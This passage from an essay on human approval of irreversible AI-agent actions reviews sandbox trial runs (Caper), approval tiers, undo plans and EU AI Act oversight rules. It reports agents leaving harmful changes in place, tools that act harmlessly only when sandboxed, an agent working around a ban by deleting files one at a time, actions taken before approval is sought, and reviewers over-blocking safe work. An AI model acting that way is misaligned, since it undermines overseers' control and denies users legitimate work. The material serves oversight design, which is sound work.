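The other protection, for irreversible actions, was to limit the possible damage. A user might let the AI agent read her email but not send any. She might also accept the risk of the agent sending a pizza to the wrong address but deny it access to her bank account.

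Holding the database changes open is the strongest part of the design. It isn't really acting first, because the changes don't become final until the user agrees, though other people may have to wait for her decision. The reversing commands are riskier. Patil and colleagues admitted that these came with no guarantee. They aimed only to limit the model to one mistake for each kind of action, which is still too many if that mistake deletes the only copy of something.

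They also doubted that checking afterwards was always best. They wrote that it makes sense to judge a cake by tasting it, but that it may be better to judge an audit report by checking how the auditor produced it.

### Asking before the irreversible step

Magentic-UI asks the user first when an action might be permanent. Its developers label each kind of action as never irreversible (scrolling down a page), always irreversible (uploading a file), or possibly irreversible (clicking a button). The program takes never-irreversible actions without asking and requests approval for always-irreversible ones. A separate language model decides which of the possibly irreversible actions need approval.

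The people in the trial mostly seemed to want this. Several wanted to approve payments, and some mentioned emails or subscriptions. Half of the participants thought adding an item to a shopping cart needed no approval, which is sensible because the user can remove it later. Four also wanted a third option besides yes and no. A reviewer who can only accept or reject can't ask for changes, much like the June board, which can no longer ask for a cheaper machine.

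Asking only about actions that are hard to undo doesn't always mean asking less often. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 recorded runs in which nobody was attacking the AI agent. Their system, which asks about actions that the user might not be able to restore exactly, would have sent 1,904 requests. A simple rule of asking before any change would have sent 1,895. The system did better on 29 recorded attacks, where it would have asked about the harmful action every time, compared with 18 times for the simple rule. All of the improvement came from treating visits to web pages as possible leaks. (These were replays, so nobody knows what a user would have answered.)

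### Trying it in a sandbox

Wu and colleagues' system, Caper, runs an action before deciding whether to allow it. When a coding program proposes a command, Caper saves a snapshot of the sandbox, the sealed-off part of the computer where the program works. It then runs the command there with the network off and records what happens. A separate AI model reads a short report of the effects and compares them with the user's request. Caper keeps the result if the model approves it. Otherwise, Caper restores the snapshot and sends the coding program the reason, so that the program can try something safer.

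Wu and colleagues compared Caper with six other systems on two sets of tasks. The first set had 682 ordinary requests, each of which could lead to a particular harm, such as leaking a password. With Caper, 6.7% of them ended in harm, compared with 14.8% to 21.2% with the other systems and 19.7% with no approval. The second set had 102 dangerous tasks in which a harmless-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each had a safe counterpart with the same request and command but a harmless tool. Caper let 7.8% of the dangerous tasks end in harm and blocked 1.0% of the safe ones.

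Most of that accuracy came from seeing what the command had actually done. When the same AI model saw only the conversation and the command, it let 17.6% of the dangerous tasks end in harm and blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. Asking the model to predict the command's effects reduced the harm to 3.9%, but it still blocked just as many safe twins, apparently because it stopped any command when its prediction left doubt.

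One of the other systems, YoloFS, shows the AI agent a summary of what it has just changed and leaves it to undo any harm. The agent reverted changes in 66 of the 102 dangerous tasks. Three of those 66 ended in harm, as did 33 of the 36 in which it reverted nothing. With YoloFS, the agent finished 22.5% of the dangerous tasks safely, compared with 60.8% with Caper.

That comparison somewhat overstates Caper's advantage. YoloFS ran inside Claude Code, while the 60.8% comes from the researchers' own setup. When they ran Caper inside Claude Code, it safely finished 40.2%. YoloFS is also designed for a person to review all the changes at the end, and the test apparently left that step out. Even so, 40.2% is well above YoloFS's 22.5%, and Caper ended in harm far less often (6.9% against 35.3%). The result can't show how much of the gain came from deciding before the changes became final and how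 much from having a separate reviewer, because Caper does both.

### Why a trial run is different

A command that has run inside Caper's sandbox isn't a fait accompli, because nobody outside has seen the result or relied on it. The network is off, so a stolen password hasn't left the sandbox, and the coding program hasn't yet received the output. Refusing takes about a second and a half of computing.

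It is like a machine that the directors can watch running and still return for a full refund, with free collection.

Two of the pressures might remain if the reviewer were a person. The German households kept their towels even when they had known from the start they could swap them, so a user might come to prefer a finished result in a sandbox simply because it exists. She might also dislike waiting for another attempt. Caper's reviewer is an AI model, so Wu and colleagues' results can't show how people would behave.

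Sandboxes have limits too. Caper checks only commands, not direct edits to files. A malicious tool could detect that it was in a sandbox and act harmlessly until it ran outside it. Nobody can try out an email or a payment this way, because what matters is its effect on the recipient. A program can prepare the email and show it to the user, but she still has to decide whether to send it.

### What a reviewer needs in order to refuse

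The most effective way to keep refusal easy is to delay an action's effects until someone approves it. The reviewer can then see the result without having to accept it. This approach works for code, documents, bookings the user hasn't confirmed and many database changes.

Somebody also has to decide what happens if she never answers. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) allows a postponed decision to expire and the system to roll the work back. This is like the German rule that treats silence as a refusal, and it suits work that the system is still holding back. It is dangerous for changes that are already live, because an automatic rollback could erase a colleague's work or switch off something that customers are using. An unanswered request about a live change should go to another person.

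When an action can't be held in a sandbox until it is approved, the reviewer should see a plan for undoing it before she approves it. *POLAR* (2026) describes a system that plans the steps to reverse an action and lets the user inspect them first. The system checks those steps against the current state of the environment but doesn't simulate everything the action will change, so a plan that looks sound could still fail. Testing the plan on a copy of the environment would help.

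The plan also needs to estimate how much time and data would be lost in undoing the action. If an AI agent proposes to reorganise 2,000 customer records, it might warn that restoring them would take an engineer twenty minutes and lose any changes customers had made in the meantime. If it proposes to email all 2,000 customers, it should state that nobody can undo this. A company could set a limit on these losses, as it could for managers, and let AI agents act without asking below the limit but make them ask above it.

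An AI agent shouldn't decide whether to keep its own changes. YoloFS's results support this, since the agent left its changes in place in about a third of the dangerous tasks. But a separate reviewer also has to be competent. When Wu and colleagues gave Caper a weaker AI model as its reviewer, a third of the dangerous tasks ended in harm even though the reviewer could see the effects.

A human reviewer may also need to do more than say yes or no. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues that an overseer must be able to inspect the evidence, change the plan, pause the work, take away the agent's access and restore a safe state. If an AI agent does something irreversible before it asks for approval, the request is "notification rather than control". *Let the Agent Do It?* adds that users should be able to rule out a whole approach, not just a single action. Otherwise an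 agent that is forbidden to delete a folder might empty it one file at a time.

These arrangements take time and money, and a company doesn't need all of them for every action. It probably needs an independent reviewer for an AI agent that can change payroll records or grant access to a building, but hardly for a draft that only its author will read.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, education and credit decisions. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can watch for faults, interpret the results and guard against trusting the system too readily. Those people must also be able to stop the system and to disregard, override or reverse what it produces.

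The article doesn't generally require anyone to approve an action beforehand. The main exception is for systems that identify people at a distance, such as by their faces. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for police and border authorities.

Reversing a system's output also does not necessarily reverse its effects. A bank can overturn an automatic loan rejection, but the applicant may already have lost the house she wanted to buy. Mitchell and colleagues point out that rules of this kind list what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether a person could realistically do it at each decision.

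As of December 2026, Article 14 doesn't yet apply to these systems, because an amendment that the European Parliament adopted in June postponed it. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that it will apply to the listed high-risk uses from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. For AI built into products that other European safety laws already cover, the date is August 2028. The duty hasn't changed. Raposo (2026), a legal scholar who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the amendment mostly just delayed the requirements.

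Even then, Article 14 won't cover many of the AI agents that write code or shop for people, because those uses aren't on the high-risk list. But an employer that uses an AI agent to reject job applicants will need someone who can overrule it, and overruling it will be much easier before the rejection letters go out.
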